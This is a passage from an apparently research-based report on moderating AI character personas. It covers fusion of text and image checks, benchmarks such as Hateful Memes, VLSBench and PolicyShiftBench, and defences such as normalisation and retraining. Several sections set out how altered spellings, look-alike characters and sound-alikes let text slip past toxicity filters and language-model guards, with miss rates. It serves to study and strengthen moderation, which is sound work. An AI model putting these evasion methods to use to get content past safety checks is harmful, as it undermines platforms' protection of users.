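Fusion means combining information from several modalities. *Multimodal Machine Learning* (2017), a survey, distinguishes two main kinds. In early fusion, the system combines features of the text and image before making any decision. In late fusion, separate models judge the text and the image, and the system combines their outputs, for example by averaging or voting. *Multimodal Classification via Modal-Aware Interactive Enhancement* (2024) divides late fusion into a hard form, which combines decisions, and a soft form, which combines scores. Blocking a persona when either check flags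 it is hard late fusion, and adding the two scores is soft late fusion.

The term "late fusion" has a different meaning in recent work on vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models that connect a separately trained image encoder to a language model. The encoder passes on a detailed representation of the image instead of a verdict, and the language model processes it along with the text, so a late-fusion model in this sense can check the two together.

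Facebook AI released a dataset in 2020 to test whether models combine text and image. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) explains the design with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a picture of a skunk but a compliment over a picture of roses. Keeping the skunk but changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" also removes the insult. These harmless variants are called benign confounders. A model that used only the caption would give the same answer for the skunk and the roses, and one answer would be wrong.

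To build the dataset, the team started with more than a million images from public social media groups. They removed memes with slurs, which the text alone would give away, and had annotators rebuild others with licensed stock photographs. Where possible, the annotators also made confounders, which are harmless versions of the hateful memes with a different picture or caption. The finished dataset had 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40% were hateful only when the picture and text were combined, and 10% were hateful because of the text or picture alone. A changed picture made 20% harmless, a changed caption made 20% harmless, and 10% were ordinary harmless memes.

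Kiela and colleagues compared several types of model with human annotators:

| System | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Image only, the better of two models | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Late fusion: average of the text and image scores | 63.2% |
| Text and image features joined, then a small neural network | 61.5% |
| Best joint model | 69.5% |
| Human annotators | 84.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. A system that correctly judged the 20% of memes that don't require combining text and image, and guessed on the rest, would score 60%. The text-only model and late fusion scored only slightly above 60%. Late fusion, which averages in the image score, beat the text-only model by 0.4 percentage points, less than the usual variation between training runs.

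The best joint model beat late fusion by about six points but was still 15 points behind people. Even trained annotators often disagreed about what was hateful, so a perfect score may not be realistic. Some accounts, including *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-placed entry in the accompanying competition, give the best model's accuracy as 64.73%. That figure comes from an earlier version of the paper by Kiela and colleagues.

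The system that joined text and image features did slightly worse than the one that used only text, so access to both inputs was not enough. In the simplest version of this approach, a linear model receives both sets of features but still computes one sum from the text and another from the image. Hessel and Lee therefore class it as additive, so it would also fail on the four Doormats.

The four-pair proof does not explain why late fusion did so badly on Hateful Memes. A meme and its two confounders cover only three of the four possible pairs. The fourth combines the new caption with the new picture, such as a remark about skunks over a picture of roses, and is also harmless. Only one pair in four is therefore harmful, as with Mia, and an additive score could in principle flag only that pair. A more likely explanation is that each classifier had learned to predict hatefulness from half a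 meme and never learned to measure the facts that mattered.

### Passing on facts instead of verdicts

A platform could still use late fusion if its separate checks reported facts about the persona instead of harm scores. Mia's image check might return "looks about nine" and her text check "romantic partner, stated age 23". A short rule could then block any romantic partner who looks under 18, and the girl in the children's mystery would still pass.

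IsekaiZero has a manual version of such a rule. A story with a character who is or looks underage needs the tag "SFW Only", which blocks sexual content, and a story with sexual themes needs the tag "18+". The platform rejects any story that has both tags. Creators choose the tags and moderators can correct them, so the rule works only if one of them has judged the avatar honestly.

Somebody also has to decide in advance which facts the checks should report. Apparent age and romantic role are obvious choices on a character platform, but Tom's red curls are not, because the checks would need information about the pupils at his school to show that the curls mattered.

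Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having a model list concepts associated with each part. The model starts with the main objects or ideas and adds related concepts over several steps. The system then searches for harmful combinations of one concept from each part. In one example, a picture of a metal flange led to "weapon component", and a text about items with an undefined function led to the sale of weapon parts. With these lists, Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 caught 79% of the harmful pairs in the dataset, up from 26% without them.

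The lists also led to more false positives. On a different dataset that included harmless examples, accuracy fell from 74% to 49%. Long lists of associations make accidental matches more likely, since an ordinary kitchen can be associated with knives, and knives with violence.

Even a model with the right facts may not combine them. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the text and image separately before judging them together. On MuPHI, a test set in which harm comes only from the combination of text and image, all six open-weight models improved with this method, but GPT-5.5, which scored about 81 out of 100 without it, got slightly worse. On Hateful Memes, only three of the six open-weight models improved.

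One of MuPHI's pictures shows a machine with hundred-dollar bills coming out of it, above the caption "look like a million bucks". A model described the picture and the caption correctly, but it called the caption a harmless idiom and missed the reference to counterfeiting.

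## How altered spelling defeats checks on names and descriptions

The examples with Mia and Doormat depend on the text classifier recognising the words on the profile. Creators can prevent this by changing the spelling. Graphika found personas of Luigi Mangione under altered names, and "Taylor Swif" and "Jeffrey Epsten" are each missing a letter. Such a change, called a text perturbation, leaves the word readable to people, but a text check may not recognise it.

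### Why one letter can matter

A simple blocklist matches only exact strings of characters. If the list contains "Epstein", the misspelling "Epsten" doesn't match, because the filter doesn't measure how similar two spellings are.

Classifiers built on language models don't need an exact match, but unusual spelling still causes them trouble. Before the model processes any text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that underlies many older classifiers, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. A common word is usually a single token, but the tokeniser has to split an unfamiliar spelling into smaller pieces. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "helllo", which becomes "hell" and "lo".

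The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token was used in the training text. The vectors for "hell" and "lo" have little to do with greetings. If the altered word is an insult, the classifier may never have learned to connect its pieces with abuse. The harm score then falls, perhaps below the threshold, unless the surrounding words keep it high.

In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) altered the toxic words in Wikipedia comments, for example by scrambling letters or swapping in similar-looking ones. A BERT classifier's recall fell from 91% to 61%. Ten English speakers rated 200 comments, and nobody saw both versions of the same comment. They did not rate the altered comments as significantly less toxic, although with only two ratings per version the test could have missed a small difference.

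Some spelling changes never reach the classifier. BERT's tokeniser removes most accents, so "Thank you" with a mark over nearly every letter becomes plain "Thank you" again, according to *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023).

### What people change, and what software missed in 2023

Wang and colleagues wanted to test moderation software with changes that people actually make, so they took 2,000 messages from collections of tweets, spam texts, shopping comments and Chinese online abuse. Three annotators judged 1,476 of the messages toxic and 121 of those deliberately altered. From these 121, the researchers derived eleven kinds of change, in broad groups that include look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, abbreviations and words split in two.

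Only about 8% of the toxic messages were altered, which fits the many personas whose profiles openly stated what was wrong with them. The share is probably higher where people know that a filter is checking them. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, examined 94 users whose messages the gaming platform had already filtered. These users then tried new spellings and code words, and refined them over time. A persona's creator may be able to do the same by editing and resubmitting a rejected profile.

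Wang and colleagues then applied the changes to toxic sentences that commercial software had caught in their original form. The table shows how often each product missed the altered versions. The Google product is Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity.

| Kind of change | Share of the 121 altered messages | Google missed | Baidu missed | Huawei missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike spelling | 36.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
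| Abbreviation | 15.7% | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Look-alike characters | 12.3% | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Word split by a space | 6.6% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The columns can't be used to rank the companies, because the researchers appear to have tested Google in English and the other two in Chinese. The rates also leave out abusive sentences that the software missed even before anyone altered them. Huawei's software flagged only 598 of 1,515 unaltered abusive sentences.

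Some of the abbreviations may also have been too short for people to recognise, since the test could reduce an insult to its first letter. Two annotators gave 1,100 altered sentences an average toxicity rating of 4.51 out of 5, but that average covers all eleven kinds of alteration, so one kind could still have been hard to read.

Ye, Le and Lee (2023) were stricter about readability in *NoisyHate*. They started with toxic comments from a news commenting platform and replaced one important word in each with an altered spelling that people had used on social media. Crowd workers had to find the altered word and judge whether it was a plausible substitute. Of the 2,120 sentences, 1,339 passed. The workers rejected more than 30% of the spellings with missing letters or special characters, but only 11% of those that used capitals to hide a second word, as in "repubLIEcans".

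On this set, Perspective's recall at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 81% to 67%. It lost about one in six of the comments it had caught, a much smaller share than in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Ye and colleagues changed only one word per sentence, while Wang and colleagues changed every word on their target list. When Wang and colleagues changed only half of those words, the software missed fewer sentences.

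These figures are out of date, and some soon stopped being accurate. Ye and colleagues repeated four attacks on Perspective from earlier papers. In one, adding a letter to an insult had cut a sentence's score from 0.84 to 0.20. By 2022 the misspelled sentence scored 0.88, and the sentences from the other three attacks all scored above 0.5 again.

### Which changes people can still read

An altered name is useful to a creator only if visitors recognise it. Seth and colleagues studied this by showing crowd workers two altered versions of a hidden English word. The workers chose the more legible one, or answered that both or neither were legible. For 93% of the pairs in the test set, at least two of three workers gave the same answer.

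The researchers then trained models to predict whether people could read a given alteration. The best model had an F1 score of 0.91, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A simple statistical model scored 0.67 using only the share of letters changed and how far each replacement was from the original. Labelling every alteration "legible" would have scored about the same. Counting changed letters is therefore a poor way to predict which altered names visitors will still recognise.

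### Measurements on newer systems

In a more recent test of a filter in use, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, 2025) sent messages to their own closed channels on Twitch, a live-streaming site, and recorded what its automatic chat filter blocked. The filter caught all 50 sensitive terms in their normal spelling, but only 4% after some small changes. It still recognised a few very common slurs under five of the six kinds of change. Twitch may have given these words special attention, and a platform could do the same for the most famous names.

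Large language models cope better with ordinary misspellings, though these are accidental and not meant to hide anything. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests, including one on translation, and concludes that GPT-4 was the most robust model and came close to human ability.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested nine language models on deliberate changes. They altered about 2,500 toxic Chinese sentences in eight ways and discarded the versions that annotators found hard to read. These are the detection rates of four models with instructions in Chinese:

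| Model | Unaltered | Sound-alike characters | First letters of the pronunciation | Traditional characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 92% | 49% | 57% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 49% | 56% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 39% | 42% | 82% |
| Qwen-turbo | 91% | 68% | 79% | 95% |

The models had little trouble with traditional characters, an established script that probably appears often in their training data. Sound-alikes were much harder. In Chinese, a sound-alike is often a normal character with a different meaning, so a model can read the text as harmless. In one example, GPT-4o mistook an altered insult for praise of a man's speaking skills.

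GPT-4o's detection rate for sound-alikes fell from 49% to 21% when the instructions were in English. This matters for platforms that write their moderation instructions in English and apply them to personas in other languages.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do better. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven detectors missed an average of 69% of toxic Chinese texts. Those texts combined altered characters with indirect wording, so it is unclear how many misses the altered characters caused.

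### Cleaning up the text first

Text normalisation converts unusual characters to standard ones before the classifier receives them. According to Wang and colleagues, commercial products had rules that removed symbols such as asterisks or turned "ä" into "a". These rules probably explain why Baidu's software missed none of the abusive sentences with inserted symbols and Huawei's missed only 2%, while Google's missed 57%.

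The same rules can damage ordinary names. Bär, German for "bear", becomes "Bar". The Russian name Вера (Vera) consists entirely of letters that look like Latin ones, so a rule that replaces look-alikes turns it into "Bepa". The check would then fail to find a real Vera on its list, and could wrongly match another name. A platform can avoid much of this by converting only words that mix alphabets and checking the original spelling as well as the converted one.

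Normalisation can also remove the offensive part. Ye and colleagues point out that changing "democRATs" to lower case turns an insult into an ordinary word.

A spelling corrector guesses which word the writer meant. Ye and colleagues tested four correctors on their set of altered spellings written by people. Google's search suggestions restored 76% of the words, and the weakest of the four restored 58%. For words with missing letters, the kind of change in "Taylor Swif" and "Epsten", the correctors restored 48% to 75%.

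Misspelled surnames are harder to correct than misspelled dictionary words. "Swif" is one letter short of the English word "swift", so an ordinary spelling corrector has a good chance of fixing it, but it can turn "Epsten" into "Epstein" only if its dictionary includes that surname. A platform could add the names of famous people and look for anything within one letter of them, but it would then also flag many ordinary names, such as "Emma Stine", which is one letter away from the name of the actress Emma Stone.

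Context can settle some of these cases. Kurita and colleagues note that "duck" may be a disguised swear word or a bird, depending on the sentence. They trained a model to restore altered words from both their letters and their surroundings. A classifier that used it lost 28% of its recall when words were altered, a modest improvement on the 33% that BERT lost.

Newer language models also have trouble restoring altered text. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked four of them to restore altered but harmless Korean sentences. GPT-4.1 did best, but none did well without examples, and five examples helped only a little.

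### Training on altered text

Another defence is to leave the text as it is and train the classifier on altered spellings. Wang and colleagues took 300 altered sentences that had fooled a BERT classifier and added them to its training data. The share of look-alike changes it missed fell from 71% to zero, and the share of sound-alike changes it missed fell from 63% to 3%. Its accuracy on the original test set fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

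This appears to have almost no drawbacks, but the test could have missed one. All 300 added sentences were toxic, so the classifier could have learned that strange spelling is itself a sign of abuse. The original test set would not reveal this unless it contained many harmless sentences with strange spelling. The mistake would be serious on a character platform, because people also alter spellings for decoration or as a joke, and fantasy characters often have invented names.

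Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on ten examples, which raised its detection rate for words reduced to their first letters from 51% to 99%. But the trained model also flagged 31% of harmless sentences, up from 3%. In Chinese, the initials "SR" can stand for either "kill someone" or "birthday". The model often flagged a sentence correctly while misinterpreting the altered word, which suggests that training made it more likely to flag sentences without making it much better at understanding altered words.

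Lee and colleagues avoided this problem with a larger and more balanced training set. They paired toxic sentences with harmless versions and altered both in the same ways, so odd spelling alone did not show whether a sentence was toxic. When they first trained XLM-R, a multilingual model, on normal spelling, it scored an F1 of 95 out of 100 on normal text but 54 on altered text. Training on the altered pairs instead raised its score on altered text to 90 and on normal text to 96. A platform training a check to detect altered celebrity names should likewise include altered names that don't belong to anyone famous.

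A platform could also add common misspellings to its blocklist. That is easy, but the list would then block more harmless text. When Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless sentences using 20 sensitive terms, such as explanations of the terms, Twitch's filter blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. A longer list of names would similarly block more history lessons and quizzes along with the impersonations.

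### From toxic sentences to the names of personas

Nearly all of this evidence concerns toxic sentences. One of the older attacks that Ye and colleagues repeated altered a real politician's surname, Corbyn, but the test measured the toxicity score Perspective gave the sentence, not whether software could still tell who was meant. Applying the results to personas is therefore an inference, and it is safest for descriptions and greetings, which are ordinary sentences and can contain the same slurs and threats that the researchers altered.

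Altering the spelling of a name can prevent a platform from linking it to a particular person, whether the platform checks a list or relies on a language model's general knowledge. Insults are different because a new spelling can lower their high harm scores, whereas a name like "Luigi Mangione" is not toxic to begin with. The miss rates for insults therefore don't show how often altered names go unrecognized. A large language model might easily connect "Taylor Swif" with the singer but fail on a less famous name.

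A name also gives a reader or a model very little information to work from. Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters because an alteration can turn one short word into another, such as "man" into "ban". In the Doormat example, the creator could likewise change the name of Tom, the pupil with red curls, to Tim. Tim is also a common name, so a spelling corrector would have no misspelling to fix.

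Other text fields may supply the missing context. The greeting of "Taylor Swif", for example, contained the correct name. The hidden definition may be even more useful, because a creator who wants a convincing imitation has to make sure the language model can identify the person. If the model can do that from an altered name, a checking model of similar ability probably could too. A platform could also ask the finished persona who it is before publishing it, much as Chai replayed old conversations. This would not catch Doormat, because Tom's classmates can get the joke even if the model has no information about him.

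The avatar can also provide context. Suppose a platform flags every name within one letter of a celebrity's, but compares the avatar with the celebrity before it blocks anything. A persona called Emma Stine with a photograph of Emma Stone would go to a moderator, and one with a picture of a cartoon robot would pass. This approach would suit the Mangione personas, whose creators relied on the picture to show who was meant. It would work less well for a persona like "Taylor Swif", whose avatar hardly resembled the singer. A text check would also still miss a name that appeared only as writing inside the picture.

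## What an avatar check can and cannot see

The image check is responsible for catching a name written inside an avatar, but many image checks don't look for names. According to *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), developers usually build these checks by training a neural network on pictures with labels such as "pornographic" or "violent". The network learns to predict only those labels for new pictures.

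Image moderation services check for fairly similar categories of content. Amazon's AWS content moderation page lists explicit or suggestive content, violence, drugs, tobacco, alcohol, hate symbols, gambling and disturbing content. OpenAI's free service scores images for sexual content, violence and self-harm. In an example from its documentation, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and less than 0.000001 for sexual content.

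An ordinary portrait contains nothing on these lists, so the photograph of the schoolboy in Doormat's profile should score close to zero, like Mia's drawing.

Classifiers also make mistakes on the harms they do cover. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four older classifiers on a public test set. Their F1 scores for sexual images ranged from 62 to 79 out of 100. The only one that also covered violence and hate scored 43 for violence and 29 for hate.

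Many avatars are drawings, which commercial moderation services haven't always distinguished from photographs. AWS (2024) announced that its image moderation could now identify animated and illustrated content. That lets a platform apply different rules to cartoons and photographs, but it doesn't establish whom a cartoon shows or how old the character looks.

### Image checks that receive the rule

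A fixed classifier applies one definition of harm everywhere, and changing that definition usually means retraining the classifier. A policy-adaptive guard model is more flexible because it is a vision-language model that receives the platform's written rule along with the picture and judges whether the picture breaks that rule. Bao and colleagues built an early system of this kind, which describes a picture, zooms in on details and compares the descriptions with the rules. The largest accuracy gain they report is 54.3%.

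Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models follow the rule they receive. For SafeEditBench, Piao and colleagues took just over 60 harmful pictures and used an image editor to make a harmless version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled every picture under five policies. The loosest policy allowed everything, while 59% of the pictures violated the strictest, which prohibited even a kiss.

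Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, scored 100 under the loosest policy and 0 under three of the others, which is consistent with approving nearly everything. QwenGuard-7B, another specialised guard, averaged 33. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model not trained for the task, averaged 48.7. Piao and colleagues trained their own guard from that model, and their best version scored 49.4, a gain of only 0.7 points on a small set of pictures.

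*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, PolicyShiftBench, with 2,000 questions about 265 pictures. Each question includes a picture and seven rules, one for each risk category. To produce the answer key, three AI models first recorded visible facts about every picture, such as "celebrity face" or "medical context", and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed logical rules then turned those facts into answers. People who answered the questions without seeing the key agreed with it about 89% of the time, so some of its answers may be wrong.

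Half the questions call for a block, so a model could score 50% by blocking everything. Song and colleagues therefore also looked at pairs of questions in which one rule allows a picture and another forbids it. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

| System | Accuracy | Accuracy on rules held back from the guard's training | Score on pairs, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 50.7% | 1.6 |
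| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 53.5% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 68.9% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 78.3% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 69.9% | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | 90.0% | n/a |

Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on pictures that appeared once with a rule that allows them and once with a rule that forbids them. They rewarded the model for telling the two cases apart, and without that reward its F1 score fell from 77 to 59. It answered in about 0.16 seconds, compared with six for Gemini.

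But a platform's own rules will probably differ from those in the training data, and on the held-back rules Gemini was eight points more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard. PolicyShiftGuard still did better on the pairs for those rules. All three general models now have successors, so the ranking may already have changed.

Such a guard could help with Mia even if it never received her text. If the text check labelled her a romance character, the platform could send her avatar to the guard with a rule against anyone who looks under 18. It would send the avatar of the girl in the children's mystery with a different rule, and that avatar would pass. Neither benchmark tests this arrangement, which works only if the guard can judge the figure's age.

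### Who the avatar shows

Some rules depend on facts about a person that aren't visible in the picture. JanitorAI's *Harassment* page, updated in November 2026, allows portraits of celebrities but not of private people. It doesn't count streamers, influencers or sex workers as celebrities. JanitorAI's *Real Life Tragedies* page adds rules for politicians and historical figures, and the platform's policy on minors covers real people under 18. Together they give the same kind of portrait very different results:

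| Person in the portrait | Allowed on JanitorAI? |
|---|---|
| A famous actor aged 40 | Yes |
| A popular streamer | No |
| A private person | No |
| A living politician or a member of their family | No |
| A real dictator, living or dead | No |
| Napoleon or Julius Caesar | Yes |
| A famous actor aged 17 | No |

Caesar held the title of dictator, but the page lists him as acceptable. A film star who won an election would presumably move from "yes" to "no" without any change to the photograph. A guard model given these rules word for word would still have to identify the person and their occupation.

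The rules cover photographs, drawn portraits, AI-generated likenesses and the cartoon character that a streamer uses online, even if it looks nothing like the streamer. The text can also determine whether a persona is allowed, because Cantina permits parodies of public figures if the name, description or behaviour makes the parody clear.

Face matching is the usual way to identify a person. A neural network converts a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and is trained to give images of the same person similar templates. The platform compares the avatar's template with those of known people and reports a match if the similarity passes a set threshold. A loose threshold produces false matches between people who look alike, and a strict one misses the same person in different lighting.

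Face matching needs a reference picture, which a platform can collect for film stars but is unlikely to have for the boy in Doormat. A general vision-language model may recognise a famous face without a reference, though some models will not name real people from their faces. A general model would have no more information about the boy than a face matcher.

A realistic AI-generated portrait may keep enough of a person's features for a face matcher to identify them. A cartoon is harder to match because it can be recognisable from a haircut and a costume even when the proportions of the face are completely different. A matcher's accuracy on photographs doesn't show how well it handles cartoons. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), for instance, concerns poor picture quality rather than artistic style.

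PolicyShiftBench has a category for brands and celebrities, but it barely tests recognition. Only one of the category's three evaluation rules forbids celebrity faces, and the half of the benchmark containing that rule has just 37 questions in the category. A tiny model that approved almost everything got all 37 right, and another that blocked almost everything got none, so the correct answer must nearly always have been "allow". GPT-5.4's 92% on these questions suggests that it rarely blocked acceptable pictures, but doesn't show that it would spot a forbidden celebrity.

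Privacy law also limits face matching. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive, so companies generally need explicit consent or another narrow legal ground to process it. Illinois requires companies to notify people and get a written release before collecting scans of their face geometry. A creator who uploads a classmate's photograph cannot consent on the classmate's behalf, even if the creator promises Cantina to use the photograph responsibly.

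A platform would need a face database of the general public to detect every private person, and that database would be a much greater intrusion than most of the personas it was meant to catch. A smaller system could hold only pictures that people or their families supplied with a complaint. It might have caught new personas of Sewell Setzer that used a different photograph of him, but the platform would still have to scan the faces in everyone else's avatars.

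### How old the figure looks

Age estimation doesn't need a reference picture of the person. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) compares several methods, including training a model to sort faces into age groups and showing the picture to a general vision-language model and asking for the age as a single number.

A model that sorts faces into age groups assigns each group a probability, and software can use these probabilities to calculate an average age. Suppose the model assigns 70% to the group from 10 to 19 and 30% to the group from 20 to 29. With 15 and 25 as rough midpoints, the estimate is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 25 = 18. A platform that blocks only estimates below 18 would approve the picture, even though the model assigned the younger group more than twice the probability of the older one.

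MiVOLO, a widely used age estimator, examines the body as well as the face, which helps when the face is small or partly hidden, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026). MiVOLO would lose that advantage with an avatar that shows only a head.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that FairFace, a model that sorts faces into age groups, was about 86% accurate on a set of photographs of adults. On two other sets that included children, it was most accurate on the children. According to the child labour paper, however, models trained mainly on adults estimate children's ages poorly, and their accuracy drops sharply for adolescents.

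These findings can both be true because a small child looks very different from an adult, while a 17-year-old can look just like a 19-year-old. FairFace also puts ages 10 to 19 in a single group, so even a correct answer in that group doesn't show whether someone is under 18. Mia's avatar looks about nine, so it should be one of the easier cases if the estimator can handle drawings.

For a platform, the average error in years is less useful than the false-adult rate, the share of minors that the estimator classifies as adults. A two-year error doesn't matter for a picture of a 50-year-old, but it can cause a 17-year-old to be classified as an adult. Sending every figure with an estimated age below 25 to a moderator would catch more teenagers, but it would also flag many acceptable characters in their early twenties.

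*VLAgeBench* (2026) tested three general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision, on two collections of face photographs. All three were sensitive to the wording of the prompt and showed demographic bias. Newer models may have improved, but a platform would want to check that its age estimates don't change when someone rewords the prompt.

The test sets in these studies consist of photographs of people with real ages. A drawn character has no date of birth, so the only standard is how old viewers think it looks, and they may disagree. Many anime-style adults have large eyes and small chins, which an estimator trained on photographs could mistake for signs of childhood. Its false positive rate might be much higher on such avatars than on photographs.

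A related problem with AI-generated avatars is that a creator can ask for a 25-year-old and get someone who looks 16. *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025) examines how well generated portraits show age. Its real photographs came only from consenting users over 18. That is a sensible privacy precaution, but it excludes minors, whom a child-safety check has to recognise.

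Sometimes the age check also depends on who the character is. JanitorAI lets creators make an adult version of a fictional character who is a minor in the original story, but bans artwork that shows the younger version. It allows no adult versions of real minors. A picture of a 17-year-old actor who looks 25 could therefore pass a perfect test of apparent age and still be forbidden.

### Writing inside the picture

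A platform can use optical character recognition (OCR) to read text in an avatar. The software finds areas that look like text and converts them into characters that a text classifier or blocklist can check. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* page describes a version in which customers supply their own list of prohibited words. Alternatively, a vision-language model can read the text as part of judging the image.

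An OCR check has to read the text in an image correctly and then match it against a blocklist. If the software misreads a letter, it compares a misspelling with the blocklist instead of the word in the image. Decorative lettering makes this more likely, and AI-generated pictures can contain shapes that resemble letters but don't spell anything.

In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether moderation software judged toxic text the same way when it appeared in an image. Their principle was that software that flags a sentence should also flag a picture of that sentence. They tested services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, using the versions available in March 2023.

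On average, the services caught 97.8% of 150 ordinary hateful, pornographic or advertising images from the internet. The pornographic images may be recognisable without reading any text, so this figure doesn't measure text recognition alone.

Wang and colleagues then changed the appearance of toxic text in ways they had found on social media. Miss rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the service and the change. Twenty crowd workers rated a sample of the altered images 4.46 out of 5 for toxicity, which suggests that most people could still understand them. Such images were fairly rare. Annotators judged 240 of the 5,000 images that the researchers collected from four platforms to be both toxic and deliberately altered.

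The researchers retrained an open-source OCR program and a BERT classifier on 1,000 altered images that had evaded them. Miss rates, which had ranged from 44% to 100% depending on the alteration, fell to between 4% and 36%. Accuracy on the original test set stayed about the same, but all the added examples were toxic, as in the retraining on altered spellings, so new false positives may have gone unnoticed.

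One of the held-back rules in PolicyShiftBench, a more recent benchmark, forbids writing that contains hate speech, profanity, signs of a scam, web links or sexual advertising. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, answered 87% of the 78 questions on this rule correctly when it reasoned before answering. Approving every picture would have scored about 65%, so the model was clearly using some of the writing.

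None of the benchmark's rules on writing mentions personal names. If Doormat's avatar showed the boy in a shirt with his school's name on it, OCR could transcribe the name perfectly and the text classifier would still have no basis for flagging it. The name would matter only in a check that also included the rest of the profile.

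## How well general models judge text and image together

A vision-language model can take a persona's name, description, greeting and avatar in a single request, so a platform could use one for a joint check without training anything. The model would then receive both Mia's romance text and the drawing of a nine-year-old, but it would still have to connect them. Researchers have built several tests of whether models make such connections, using memes, sets of pictures, and questions to a chatbot with a picture attached. These tests measure a skill that a joint check needs, but none of them uses personas, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well such a check would work.

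### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

A model can score well on a test item without combining the text and image if the text alone reveals the answer. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this fault in several widely used safety tests. One item paired a picture of gambling with a question that mentioned an "online gambling site".

Researchers gave Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older version of Meta's guard model, the items from four tests with and without the pictures. When the model judged a pair of text and image harmful, it nearly always judged the text alone harmful too. In one test, the share of items judged harmful fell only from 91.4% to 91.1% without the pictures. On its own, this is weak evidence, because a guard model that ignored pictures would produce the same numbers.

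Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to respond safely, using text-only examples. On three of the older tests, the trained model refused or gave a warning at least about 96% of the time. Hu and colleagues also built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question sounds innocent. One asks about "fast results with this equipment" beside a picture of drugs and syringes. On VLSBench, the same model refused or warned only 14% of the time.

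LLaVA-1.5 is now very old, but text that reveals the risk would inflate a new model's score in the same way. A platform that chose a model by its score on such a test might only be adding a second text check.

VLSBench removes hints of harm from the text but not always from the image. An image classifier that detects drugs could flag syringes from the image alone. Every image-text pair in VLSBench is also harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

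### Pairs that are harmful only in combination

Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple assembled 8,187 pairs for *VLSU* (2026), each with a real photograph and a short question or remark. They had the photograph, the text and the pair each rated as safe, borderline or unsafe. A borderline pair touches on a harmful subject but has an educational or informative purpose. Three ratings with three levels each allow 27 combinations, of which 17 occurred regularly. Some of the others make no sense in practice, since a clearly unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe.

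Models rated the pair correctly about 90% of the time when the photograph, the text and the pair were all unsafe. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, depending on the model, when the photograph and text were each safe but unsafe together. One example is a view from a rooftop with the remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Mia's profile is also this kind of case if the platform permits adult romance.

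The 20–55% range covers five models and probably only about 40 pairs. The paper lists 126 comparisons between annotators for this combination, and three annotators produce three comparisons per pair. With so few pairs, one model's score could easily be off by 15 percentage points, but the drop from 90% is still too large to be due to chance.

Some of the misses may also be less serious in practice. A model got no credit for calling an unsafe pair "borderline", but a platform could send borderline personas to a moderator.

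The 20–55% range is also out of date. The preprint of *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2025) reported it after testing eleven models, none newer than Gemini 2.5. The final version covers seventeen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but repeats the same range.

Palaskar and colleagues also asked models to rate each photograph and each text alone, to find out where the mistakes came from. In 34% of the wrong verdicts on pairs, the model had rated both parts correctly, so it must have gone wrong in combining them. In the rest, it had misjudged at least one part. The 34% is a share of all wrong ratings, including harmless pairs called borderline, and not of missed harm alone.

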